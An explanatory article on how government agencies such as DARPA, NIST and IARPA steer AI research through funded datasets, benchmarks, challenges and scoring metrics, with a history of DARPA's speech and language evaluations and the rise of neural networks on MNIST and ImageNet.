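# How state-funded datasets and challenge programs steer the direction of AI capabilities

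## Datasets, benchmarks and challenges, and the agencies that pay for them

Governments can influence what artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good at without building any themselves. A public agency chooses a task, pays for training examples, sets the scoring rule, and gives money or recognition to the groups that score well. The United States defence research agency DARPA adopted this way of running AI research in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, credit it with laying the groundwork for how machine learning now measures progress. The practice has also spread to the sciences. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict protein structure, which had far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running public contest called CASP.

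### A small example: reading digits

Suppose an agency wants software that reads handwritten digits. It pays people to collect 1,200 images and label each one with the digit it shows. It publishes 1,000 of the labelled images as training data, which research groups use to build and adjust their systems. It keeps the other 200, the held-out test set, from the competitors until scoring, so that a system cannot succeed by memorising them. A program that only stored the published images and their labels would get all 1,000 right, but it would have to guess at a new image and would be right about one time in ten.

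The agency also needs a metric, a rule that turns a system's answers into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of images read correctly, but a different metric can change which system ranks first. Suppose one system reads 184 of the 200 test images correctly and misreads 16, while a more cautious one reads 170 correctly, misreads five and declines to answer on 25. The first system has the higher accuracy. But a bank that reads cheques might prefer to deduct ten points for a misreading and one for a refusal, in which case the first system would lose 160 points and the cautious one only 75.

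A benchmark combines a task, a dataset and a scoring rule so that researchers can compare AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka add a fourth part, the leaderboard, which publicly ranks the systems by score. Their example is MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, and researchers now regard it as solved. Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed the dataset to other researchers.

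A challenge is a time-limited public contest with a fixed task, published rules and a reward for the best or first success. The agency could run one by announcing a closing date and offering $100,000 to the group with the best score. It could instead offer an inducement prize, which is money promised in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal and paid only on success. For example, it could promise the $100,000 to the first group whose system reads 198 of the 200 images. *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) describes a current contest in which the US Department of Homeland Security invites entrants to develop algorithms that detect and identify biological threats.

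The agency wants to know how well a system would do on all the digits it might later be given. A test score estimates this, and how far the agency can trust the estimate depends on how it built the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that are sufficient for the score to stand in for accuracy on the later images: the test images play no part in building the system, they are independent draws from the same source as the later images, and there are enough of them. Two hundred images are rather few, because a score of 90% then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points. The system's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 86% and 94%, and a lead of four images over a rival may well be luck.

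Repeated use of the same test makes matters worse. If fifty systems were tested on it, each with a true accuracy of 90% and making independent mistakes, the best would probably score close to 95% by chance alone. An agency can limit how often each group submits, or collect fresh test images for every round. The source of the images also matters, because it partly determines whom the finished system will serve. If all 1,200 images came from American schoolchildren, the agency would learn little from the scores about how well the systems read French envelopes, where many people put a bar through the seven.

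### The agencies

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is part of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The Eisenhower administration founded it four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Its task is to develop breakthrough technology for national security, and it mostly pays companies and universities to do the research. Its budget is more than $3 billion a year, according to *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* by Jinendra Ranka, who was a DARPA program manager from 2008 to 2013.

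The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the US intelligence agencies. The government set it up in 2007, modeled on DARPA. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, it hands its research results to the intelligence agencies and does not deploy technology itself. In a talk covered by Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said a quarter of its budget went to testing.

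The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is the government's measurement laboratory. It has often done the scoring under DARPA's common task method, in which many teams work on one defined task with shared data and a neutral body scores them. NIST also runs its own tests. In July 2026 it opened a voluntary AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on data the developers never see (NIST, 2026). The announcement lists three opening tasks, all in image analysis.

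The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950, pays for basic research across the sciences, mainly at universities and mainly in response to researchers' own proposals. The much smaller Linguistic Data Consortium started in 1992 at the University of Pennsylvania with DARPA money. It collects, stores and licenses recordings and texts for language research. In the digit example, DARPA would pay for the work, the consortium would distribute the 1,000 training images and NIST would hold back the other 200.

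### How an agency commissions work

At DARPA, the decision to pursue a subject starts with a single program manager. Program managers are scientists and engineers on fixed terms. Their first contract runs for two years, and most stay for three to five. According to Ranka, a manager usually arrives with an idea and then needs between a few weeks and several years to win approval for it. Often the manager first pays for a "seedling", a short study meant to move an idea "from disbelief to doubt". The manager must also answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, director in the 1970s, drew up for judging proposals. The first seven cover the aim, current practice, what is new, who would care, the risks, the cost and the time needed. The last is which "mid-term and final 'exams'" will show whether the program has succeeded. Federal Times (2017) reported that the questions were printed on the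 back of employees' identity cards.

Once the director approves, the manager spends about a month writing a Broad Agency Announcement, a public call that sets out the goal, the metrics and how DARPA will judge proposals. Companies and universities then have 45 to 60 days to respond. The manager and a team of government experts take about two months to choose among the proposals, and the paperwork takes another three. Ranka gives a total of about six months from approval to the start of work, although these steps add up to nearly eight. The schedule for a recent program, MATHBAC, is closer to six. DARPA (2026) posted the call on April 7, asked for proposals by June 16 and planned to start 34 months of work, in two phases, on September 15.

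The manager has wide control over a running program, but the director can stop it if it misses its metrics. Ranka estimates that only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and go into use. Histories of DARPA tend to focus on those few, so they can make such funding seem more successful than it usually is.

Agencies can provide the money in several legal forms, including grants, contracts and prizes. A grant supports research that the recipient has proposed. A university group might ask for $300,000 to study how machines read handwriting. It would report on its progress but would not have to repay the money if it failed to produce a working digit reader. Under a contract, the agency buys something it has specified, such as a reader with 95% accuracy by a certain date. The agency pays the company at each milestone and can end the contract if the company falls behind. With a prize,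 the agency pays only after someone succeeds. It does not have to guess who that will be, but entrants must fund their own attempts and bear the loss if they fail, so a group with no savings or sponsor may be unable to take part.

US agencies also use "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most of the ordinary rules for purchases and grants and leave more terms open to negotiation. DARPA's call *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) allows contracts, grants and other transactions. IARPA chose other transactions for the five AI programs it opened in April 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*.

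### Steering, speed and what would have happened anyway

The direction of AI progress means which tasks, methods and properties improve, not how fast AI improves overall. An agency influences which tasks improve when it pays for images of digits rather than recordings of speech. The five programs that IARPA (2026) opened do this by focusing on geospatial imagery, circuit design, linguistic trends and videos from open sources, all chosen because intelligence analysts need them.

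Agencies can separately steer which methods researchers use. A call for proposals might accept only neural networks, though Ranka advises managers to state metrics that do not presuppose a solution and to fund diverse approaches. An agency can also favour a method without naming it. If it releases a million labelled digits instead of a thousand, systems that learn from examples gain an advantage over systems that follow hand-written rules.

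When several systems can do the same job, the metric determines which of their properties is rewarded. The bank's scoring rule favoured caution over accuracy, and other rules might favour low energy use or resistance to deliberate tampering. AI Forge, a research program that NSF and DARPA announced in 2026, targets properties of this kind. Its 15 research challenges fall under interpretability (making a system's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping its behaviour within set bounds) and robustness against attack. The two agencies argue that private industry does too little research on such problems because they lack immediate commercial uses.

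This differs from making AI as a whole advance faster. Cheaper computer chips tend to improve digit reading, speech recognition and translation together. If errors in digit reading halve after an agency publishes its digit images, while errors in speech recognition barely change, the agency may have altered the direction of progress. If both halve, the cause is probably more general.

Even the first pattern would not prove that the agency's program caused the improvement. Suppose the best system misread 40 of the 200 test images in the year the agency published its data, and ten of them three years later. Computers also became faster in those years, and postal companies may have been about to collect their own images. The agency can claim credit only for the program's additionality, the part of the outcome that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the public money. If companies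 would have reached ten errors two years later without the program, it brought that result forward by two years. That could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what the earlier result made possible.

Evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without an agency's funding, so they may estimate it from a similar unfunded task, the trend before the program began, or applicants who narrowly missed funding. These comparisons can mislead. Agencies tend to choose problems that look ready for progress, and DARPA's seedlings exist partly to find them, so a funded task might have improved faster than similar tasks anyway. Funding can also affect work it was not meant to advance, which is called spillover. If a technique from the digit program also improves speech recognition, comparing the two tasks understates the program's effect. If the program drew good researchers away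 from speech, the comparison overstates the gain to AI as a whole. Spillover is likely wherever results are public, and DARPA promises in *Structured for innovation* that its awards for fundamental research carry no restrictions on publication.

### Differential technology development

Some people want to steer technology so that protection is ready before the danger arrives. Differential technology development means trying to make risk-reducing technology arrive earlier relative to risk-increasing technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea, under the name "differential technological development", in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 essay on threats to humanity's survival. The practice may be far older. *Differential technology development: speeding up to slow down disasters?*, a book chapter, cites the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare among threatened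 cities in the hope of making aggression impractical.

Bostrom argued that bans are weak. If a technology has large commercial potential, some country or company will probably develop it, and for the most dangerous inventions a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps their order. In biology this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom treated work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries were doing it.

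The sorting was open to dispute from the start. Bostrom placed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human intelligence) among the technologies worth having early. He argued that it could reduce many other risks and that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, where the early advance of low-emission technologies can limit the harm from high-emission ones. They offer the approach as one consideration among several in governing new technology, and its use depends on being able to foresee effects and change timing. In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies into three kinds, which a coal-fired power station can illustrate:

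- **Safety technology** modifies the risky technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the station's chimney is an example.
- **Defensive technology** lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is. A flood barrier protects a city from rising seas while the station goes on burning coal.
- **Substitute technology** provides a similar benefit with less risk, as a wind farm does when it supplies the same electricity.

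The Homeland Security contest that Camden describes would count as defensive, since a detector of biological threats does not alter the pathogens. A funder of datasets and contests can try to speed up the detector's development, but it has no direct means to slow the weapon's. Its data may also help attackers, because many datasets are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a collection of malicious programs, with notes on how each one breaks into a computer, can train a system to recognise attacks, but an attacker can study the same notes.

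## How DARPA's shared tests revived speech and language research

DARPA developed the common task method after American agencies had largely lost confidence in research on speech and language.

### The collapse of funding

The first public demonstration of machine translation, in 1954, set off a boom. Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, date its end to 1966, when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, then attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, "Whither Speech Recognition?". His main complaint was about method. He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons,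 and that nobody learned anything definite from it. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, quotes his verdict that such work was "an experience, not an experiment".

Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's two attacks for a funding winter that lasted until the mid-1980s. One large exception was DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program, which began in 1971. According to *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), the program's target was to have a system working within five years that accepted connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted subject. The system had to make fewer than 10% semantic errors (errors of meaning, not merely of wording) and could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

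Two teams at Carnegie Mellon University tried very different designs. Hearsay combined separate modules, each with its own expertise in sounds, words or grammar, which shared their guesses. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. Each state has a probability of leading to the next and a probability of producing a given sound, and researchers estimate these numbers from recordings. The program then looks for the word sequence W that makes the following product largest:

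P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of hearing that sound if someone spoke those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say them.

Harpy, which built on Dragon's approach and borrowed some ideas from Hearsay, beat the target on time. But its training and test recordings came from the same five speakers, and it could handle only a narrow set of sentences, so its success gave little evidence of how well it would recognize other speakers. DARPA ended the program in 1976 and funded little speech research in the next ten years.

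### The common task method, step by step

Liberman, a linguist who took part in DARPA's language programs from the mid-1980s, argues that the common task method was an answer to Pierce. Teams had to submit to neutral scoring and explain how their systems worked. The first test took place in March 1987. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, by David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (which became NIST in 1988), sets out its rules.

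DARPA first defined the task as questions and commands that a naval officer might put to a database of ships. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989) describes how BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, worked out the details with a Navy laboratory. They composed about 1,000 sentences, replaced particular names with classes such as "ship", and used the resulting patterns to generate about 2,850 sentences.

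The second step was a shared corpus called Resource Management, made up of Texas Instruments' recordings of people reading sentences aloud. In one part of the design, 160 speakers each read 40 sentences, for "speaker-independent" systems meant to recognise anyone. In another, 12 speakers each read 600 training sentences, for "speaker-dependent" systems fitted to one voice.

The third step was to hold back test data. About half the recordings were for training, and the bureau released the rest in small batches. In late February 1987 it sent sets of 100 test sentences to the first two competitors, BBN and Carnegie Mellon. They could not tune their systems by running the test recordings repeatedly, and they had to count every sentence, including any their systems failed to understand.

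These precautions did not keep the test sentences secret. Both teams had the full list of sentences, and Pallett notes that some of their grammars (rules for which words may follow which) drew on it, including the test sentences. BBN later measured the effect on independent sentences, where a grammar built from the list gave 22% errors and a more flexible statistical grammar gave 10%. Part of the gap arose because people used word pairs that were not in the list.

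The fourth step was common scoring. In March 1987 each team still used its own scoring program, and the outputs were hard to compare. BBN's system wrote San Diego as two words, although the agreed vocabulary listed it as one. Carnegie Mellon's sometimes wrote "CITRUS-1" to mark one way of pronouncing "citrus". The bureau combined the best features of the teams' programs into standard software, which it distributed for the October 1987 test. The teams ran this software themselves and sent their systems' output to the bureau for further analysis.

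Finally, each team had to reveal its methods to DARPA and its rivals at the meeting where it presented its results. BBN had found, to its surprise, that its system worked best with a single pronunciation for each word, while some other teams used ten or more. According to Schwartz and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon's system "improved dramatically" when the university took BBN's advice and removed the extra pronunciations.

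### Word error rate

The main metric was the word error rate. The scoring software lines up the system's output with a reference, the correct transcript, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where the system wrote the wrong word; deletions (D), where it missed a word; and insertions (I), where it added one. If the reference contains N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

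Suppose a speaker says "show all ships in the Bering Strait" and the system writes "show ships in a Bering Strait now". It has deleted "all", substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "now". The speaker said seven words, so three errors give an error rate of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words.

The percentage of words recognised correctly makes a system look better than its word error rate does, because it ignores insertions. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* gives 2.5% substitutions, 1.5% deletions and 2.5% insertions as typical of the best results of October 1987. A system with these rates recognised 96% of the words correctly but had a word error rate of 6.5%.

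The software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, which can hide errors. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated a very poor system that got only 19% of words right, deleted 26.9% and inserted as many words as the reference contained. The software paired stray insertions with missing words and counted each pair as a substitution. It put deletions at 0.16% and the total error rate at about 154%, when the true total was 181%. For a system as good as the best of 1987, the bias was less than a tenth of a percentage point for each kind of error, so the metric became more trustworthy as systems improved.

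### The tests of 1987 and 1988

BBN entered BYBLOS, a speaker-dependent system that used hidden Markov models. Accounts differ on what Carnegie Mellon entered. Some name Sphinx, a statistical system that *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) dates to 1987. But an editorial note in Pallett's paper on the June 1988 test identifies the March 1987 entry as ANGEL, an older system that relied on experts' knowledge of speech sounds. Carnegie Mellon reported Sphinx's results in April 1988, on 150 sentences from the earlier tests.

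The March 1987 test was not a fair comparison of statistical and rule-based methods, although histories often present it as a victory for statistics. BYBLOS, the statistical system, did well, and Schwartz and colleagues, describing their own work, call it the first system in the program to produce reasonable results. But it was tested on four speakers whose voices it had trained on, while ANGEL was tested on ten new speakers. BBN estimated that a speaker-independent system made two to three times as many errors as a well-trained speaker-dependent one. The bureau corrected this imbalance in June 1988 by testing both kinds of system on the same 300 sentences. By then BBN, Carnegie Mellon and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were all using hidden Markov models. Carnegie Mellon's switch to them is probably better evidence for statistical methods than the first scores were.

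Accounts also differ on who devised the method. Church credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, with restarting the funding by insisting on evaluation. Others credit Allen Sears, who ran DARPA's speech program before Wayne. The dates favour Sears, or at least his time in charge. Pallett cites a DARPA draft on evaluation from December 1985 and his own outline of the test procedures from August 1986, while AI Magazine (2020) dates Wayne's first term at DARPA to 1988–1992. Wayne had a long career in defence and intelligence and may have pressed for the idea from another post, but he was not DARPA's manager when the tests began. Sears took part in one of the tests in September 1987. He, Pallett and a third man read sentences to BYBLOS live, and it got 4.4% of Sears's words wrong, 5% of Pallett's and 12% of the third man's.

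BBN's results on the recorded sentences improved quickly. The "word-pair" grammar in the table allowed only pairs of words that the task's sentence patterns could produce, which left about 60 possible next words on average. Without a grammar, any of the roughly 1,000 words could come next.

| Test | Error rate, word-pair grammar | Error rate, no grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1987 | 10.1% | 35% |
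| October 1987 | 7.5% | 32% |
| Mid-1988 | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| February 1989 | 2.9% | 15.3% |

*BYBLOS word error rates, from Schwartz and colleagues. The early 1987 figures are 100% minus the reported accuracy.*

The shared test does not account for all of these gains. The error rate halved between October 1987 and the 1988 test, but during that time BBN also moved its software to new workstations on which it ran about ten times faster. The researchers could then try many more variations and give the system more information about how the sound changed over time. The test sentences also varied in difficulty. For October 1987, the bureau deliberately included 40 that BYBLOS had got wrong in March under at least one condition.

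By 1988 the test was also becoming too easy. Its 300 sentences contained about 2,500 words, so an error rate of 3.4% meant only about 85 mistakes. When BBN added a technique called smoothing, the error rate on this test fell to 2.7%, a difference of fewer than 20 words. On the next test, smoothing raised the error rate from 2.9% to 3.1%. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that there were too few errors to measure performance reliably, and BBN designed a harder grammar.

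### Why progress continued

Liberman gives several reasons why the method worked. It protected the program from Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit", because sponsors could see whether scores were improving. The scoring software was automatic and public, so teams could test each small change. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Because everyone shared methods, data and a metric, the meetings became valuable enough that groups attended without DARPA funding.

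Participation in DARPA's shared tests grew. BBN and Carnegie Mellon, both funded by DARPA, were the only competitors in March 1987. By November 1993, 11 groups took part in the main speech test. In a machine translation evaluation reported by Weinstein (1994), 16 of the 19 participants were volunteers without DARPA support. DARPA was therefore steering the work of groups that it did not pay, while providing only the data and the scoring.

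It is harder to say how much would have happened without the shared tests. Statistical speech recognition did not depend on them. Dragon had used it in the 1970s, and IBM was already estimating word probabilities from about 250 million words of text, far more than the DARPA teams had. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), Church and Hestness claim only that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. If so, without the tests, public money for speech research would have returned later. IBM would have continued its work, but its methods might have spread more slowly. Most of these histories come from people who took part. *Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001), a more detached assessment, attributes the claim of performance gains to others and points out that the laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions. The shared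 tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried.

### Harder speech

As scores approached the limit on one corpus, DARPA moved to a harder one. The next task after Resource Management was the Air Travel Information Service, in which people asked a computer about flights in their own words instead of reading prepared sentences. The system had to recognise the question and then find the answer in a database. By 1994 the best systems misrecognised fewer than 5% of words.

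To test speech recognition with large vocabularies, DARPA turned to recordings of people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles aloud. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes the November 1993 test, which they helped design. Every team had to take a central "hub" test. In one version, all teams used the same word probabilities and about 62 hours of training speech, so no team could win simply by collecting more data. Nine optional "spokes" covered problems such as background noise, foreign accents and unfamiliar microphones. In most spokes, a team ran its system with and without the technique it was studying, to isolate its effect. Nobody entered the spoke that used articles from a different newspaper, although a buyer would have wanted to know how well a system coped with new material. The best error rate on the main large-vocabulary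 test was about 12% in 1993 and about 7% in 1994.

Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, was much harder because people interrupt each other, mumble and leave sentences unfinished. IBM's system got about 43% of the words wrong in 1995 and about 15% in 2004. From 1996 to 1999, NIST ran tests on broadcast news, which mixes studio speech with interviews, music and poor phone lines. The best systems got about 27% of the words wrong in the first year and 13.5% in 1998. These rates cannot be compared across corpora, since a system with 13.5% errors on broadcast news in 1998 was far more capable than one with 10% on naval questions in 1987.

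The Linguistic Data Consortium made it practical to run so many tests. In 1987, competitors received their data from the bureau under a DARPA program. Once the consortium existed, researchers outside the program could get the same recordings and keep using them after the program ended. Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus report in *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* that all of NIST's broadcast news tests used corpora that the consortium distributed.

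### Extracting information from text

Speech recognition can be scored against a careful listener's transcript, but text understanding has no equivalent answer key. In the late 1980s, research groups mostly compared their systems with their own earlier versions. DARPA's Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, solved this by having systems fill in a form about each text. For a report of a bombing, the form might ask for the date, place, attackers, target and number of people hurt. Human readers filled in the forms first, and a program compared each system's entries with theirs.

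The scores were recall, the share of the correct entries that the system found, and precision, the share of its own entries that were correct. Suppose the answer key has ten entries and a system fills in eight, six of them correctly. Its recall (R) is 60% and its precision (P) is 75%. The organisers combined the two in the F-measure:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

With β set to 1, recall and precision count equally, and this system scores about 67%. Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight and lowers the score to about 63%, because the system's recall is lower than its precision. An intelligence agency that feared missing an attack might prefer to set β to 2.

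The early conferences used short Navy messages. The third, in 1991, used news reports of terrorism in Latin America, and the fifth, in 1993, added business news and Japanese text. In 1995 the organisers split off a simpler task, finding the names of people, places and organisations, and called it "named entity" recognition. The best systems scored above 90% on names but below 60% on the full forms, which showed researchers that the forms were the harder problem.

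People had written programs to pull facts from text before, but the conferences gave the problem a definition, public data and a regular meeting, and it became a separate field called information extraction. However, the form defined the field, so a system could do well without understanding anything the form left out. Work in the field continued after the conferences ended in 1998. NIST's 2008 list, *Benchmark Tests*, shows a successor, Automatic Content Extraction, running from 1999. A separate series, the Text Retrieval Conference, covered searching for documents.

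### Scoring translations

Translation was harder still to score, because a sentence has many good translations. Suppose the reference is "the minister left Cairo on Tuesday" and a system produces "on Tuesday the minister departed from Cairo". The meaning is the same, but turning the system's output into the reference takes at least six word edits. Since the reference has six words, the word error rate is 100%.

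DARPA returned to machine translation in 1991 and at first relied on human readers to evaluate the systems. In the early 1990s, these readers rated how much of the original meaning each translation kept and how natural the English was, and they answered comprehension questions about the text. This was expensive and slow, so teams could not test their systems every hour as the speech researchers did.

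IBM researchers working with DARPA money removed this obstacle with BLEU, an automatic metric published in 2002. BLEU counts how many runs of one to four words in the system's output also appear in one or more human translations, and it penalises output that is too short. In the example, five of the seven single words match, and so do two of the six pairs, "on Tuesday" and "the minister". BLEU penalises the order of the phrases much less than word error rate did. But it gives no credit for "departed from", which is also correct, so it is more useful for comparing systems over many sentences than for judging a single sentence.

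NIST began annual translation tests in 2001, mainly from Arabic and Chinese into English. A larger DARPA program called GALE followed, with its own translation tests from 2006. GALE brought people back into the scoring by having an editor change each system's output as little as possible until it had the right meaning. The score was the number of edits divided by the number of words in the reference. This is close to word error rate, except that the editor produces a new reference to suit each system's wording. By 2008 the choice of scoring rule had become a research problem of its own, and that year NIST started another series to test the metrics themselves.

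### Companies take over

Companies had been involved from the start and gradually took control. James Baker, who built the original Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded a company of the same name and spent 15 years developing its dictation software. Microsoft included tools for speech applications with Windows 95. DARPA's funding for speech research declined in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. The agency started new programs in the 2000s, during Wayne's second term, but by then it was no longer the main source of data.

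The advantage had moved to companies with large numbers of users. Huang and colleagues write that commercial systems benefited mostly from the huge amounts of data that companies collected online, including billions of search queries a month. No public corpus could match this. From about 2010, researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft sharply cut error rates by using deep neural networks (models with many layers of adjustable connections). IBM reached an error rate of about 8% on Switchboard in 2015, and Microsoft reached 5.1% in 2017, roughly the rate of professional transcribers. *Twenty Five Years of Evolution in Speech and Language Processing* (2023) attributes the previous decade's rapid progress mainly to deep learning, large datasets, computing power and demand for applications. Companies supplied much of all four, although they still reported their gains on Switchboard,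 a DARPA-era corpus, using DARPA's metric.

By 2026, the standard public tests of clear English speech could no longer separate the best systems. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, a tracker updated in April 2026, reports error rates below 2% for strong systems on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, and below 4% on the noisier part. BYBLOS had a higher error rate in 1987, even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a speaker whose voice it had been trained on. Systems still make more errors when several people talk at once or when the speaker is far from the microphone.

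## How a shared test decides which methods survive

DARPA's speech teams were free to choose their methods, yet by June 1988 the main teams were all using hidden Markov models. A sponsor that fixes only a task and a metric still influences which methods researchers use, because some methods improve that metric much more than others.

### One number in place of several

Suppose a benefits office wants software to separate claims the office can pay at once from those it should check. One group submits a neural network, and another submits a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. The office runs both systems on 100 claims that weren't used to build them, then asks its clerks to find the reason for each decision.

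| Method | Correct decisions | Decisions clerks could explain | Score for accuracy alone | Score with a bonus for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94 | 20 | **94** | 98 |
| Decision tree | 90 | 85 | 90 | **107** |

*Invented results for 100 claims. The bonus is a fifth of a point for each decision that clerks could explain. Bold marks the winner.*

If the bonus is b points, the tree wins when 90 + 85b > 94 + 20b, which means b must be above 4/65, or about 0.06. An office that cares even slightly about explanations should therefore prefer the tree. If it scores only accuracy, b is zero and the network wins.

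More training data can widen the gap between the network and the tree. Suppose the office releases ten times as many past claims. The network rises to 97 correct decisions, while the tree, which must stay short enough for a clerk to follow, rises only to 91. The tree now wins only if its bonus is above 6/65, about 0.09. Researchers who work on trees then have a reason to switch to networks.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks ended a stalemate in AI research as a whole by putting predictive accuracy above every other criterion. They interviewed 45 people, including former DARPA and NIST staff, academics and company researchers. In most sciences, they write, researchers judge one another's work slowly and by several criteria at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, efficiency and how much it explains. Early AI researchers could not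 agree on which criteria mattered, so rival schools continued side by side without settling their disputes.

The other criteria gradually lost importance. Early papers on machine learning often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which could show that a method learned well from little data. Tables of accuracy, with the best score in bold, largely replaced these graphs. Eventually, a record score became close to a requirement for publication at the major conferences.

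Language researchers remember the change in similar terms. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Senior researchers recalled an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA funded work without requiring deliverables. One credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". Others named Charles Wayne and Allen Sears. DARPA had been scoring speech systems since 1987, so Tether cannot have introduced metrics, but he may have imposed them on language research that DARPA had not previously scored.

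The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was a loss. One complained that the immediate goal of a typical paper is now "to get another 2%" and the bold entry in the table. Others said that benchmarks had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but worked badly.

### From census forms to MNIST

The history of MNIST, the digit benchmark, shows that a public dataset can end up being used for purposes far from its sponsor's problem. After the 1990 census, NIST and the Census Bureau wanted to know how well existing systems could read handprinted characters. According to NIST, 29 groups from North America and Europe responded. Each received a database of separate letters and digits for training and later a similar one for testing, and all but three sent in results.

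The sponsors were careful not to overstate what the scores meant. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) begin *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* by warning that the contest covered only isolated characters, so the results could not be used to compare systems for processing whole forms. They also had not supervised the participants' test runs. Their only recommendation to buyers was to test any system thoroughly on the buyers' own data.

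Christopher Burges, who co-wrote that report, later created MNIST from NIST's images with Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), NIST's training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high school students, so systems that learned from one group's handwriting had to read another's. Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two sources before dividing them into new training and test sets. They also scaled and centred the digits.

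Mixing the writers made the test statistically cleaner, because the training and test images now came from the same population. But it also removed a difficulty that real users would face, which is handwriting from people unlike those in the training data. Public money had paid for the images, but researchers at Bell Labs, a corporate lab, decided what a good score on them would mean. Researchers then used the benchmark for decades to compare methods in general, which had little to do with the census.

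Several kinds of method, including neural networks, did well on MNIST at first. The textbook lists an error rate of 1.0% for one support vector machine, a method that separates categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin on either side. With small datasets and slow computers, different methods could compete on accuracy, and researchers could choose among them for other reasons.

### ImageNet and the break of 2013

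Koch and Peterson wanted to see when this variety ended. They searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords tied to five families of methods, and estimated how fast papers on each family were appearing. Decision trees and other methods that people could inspect were popular in the early 1990s, support vector machines rose in the middle of the decade, and non-parametric Bayesian models followed in the 2000s. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013. Papers on the other families kept appearing at roughly the same rate, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

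The 2012 ImageNet contest is usually cited to explain how a shared test decides which methods survive. Entrants had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. A neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, which LeCun built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), compared with LeNet's 10,000 or so. Its builders could train it because they used graphics chips, which perform many calculations at once, and because ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled images. Other families of methods could not exploit the chips or the data to the same extent. The best error rate in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

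ImageNet is weaker evidence than MNIST for the influence of public money. Koch and Peterson describe it as an academic project that was feasible only because its creators could pay online workers less than the minimum wage to label the images. They do not say who provided the money. DARPA's influence is easier to see in the contest's format (shared data, one main score and a ranking) than in its budget.

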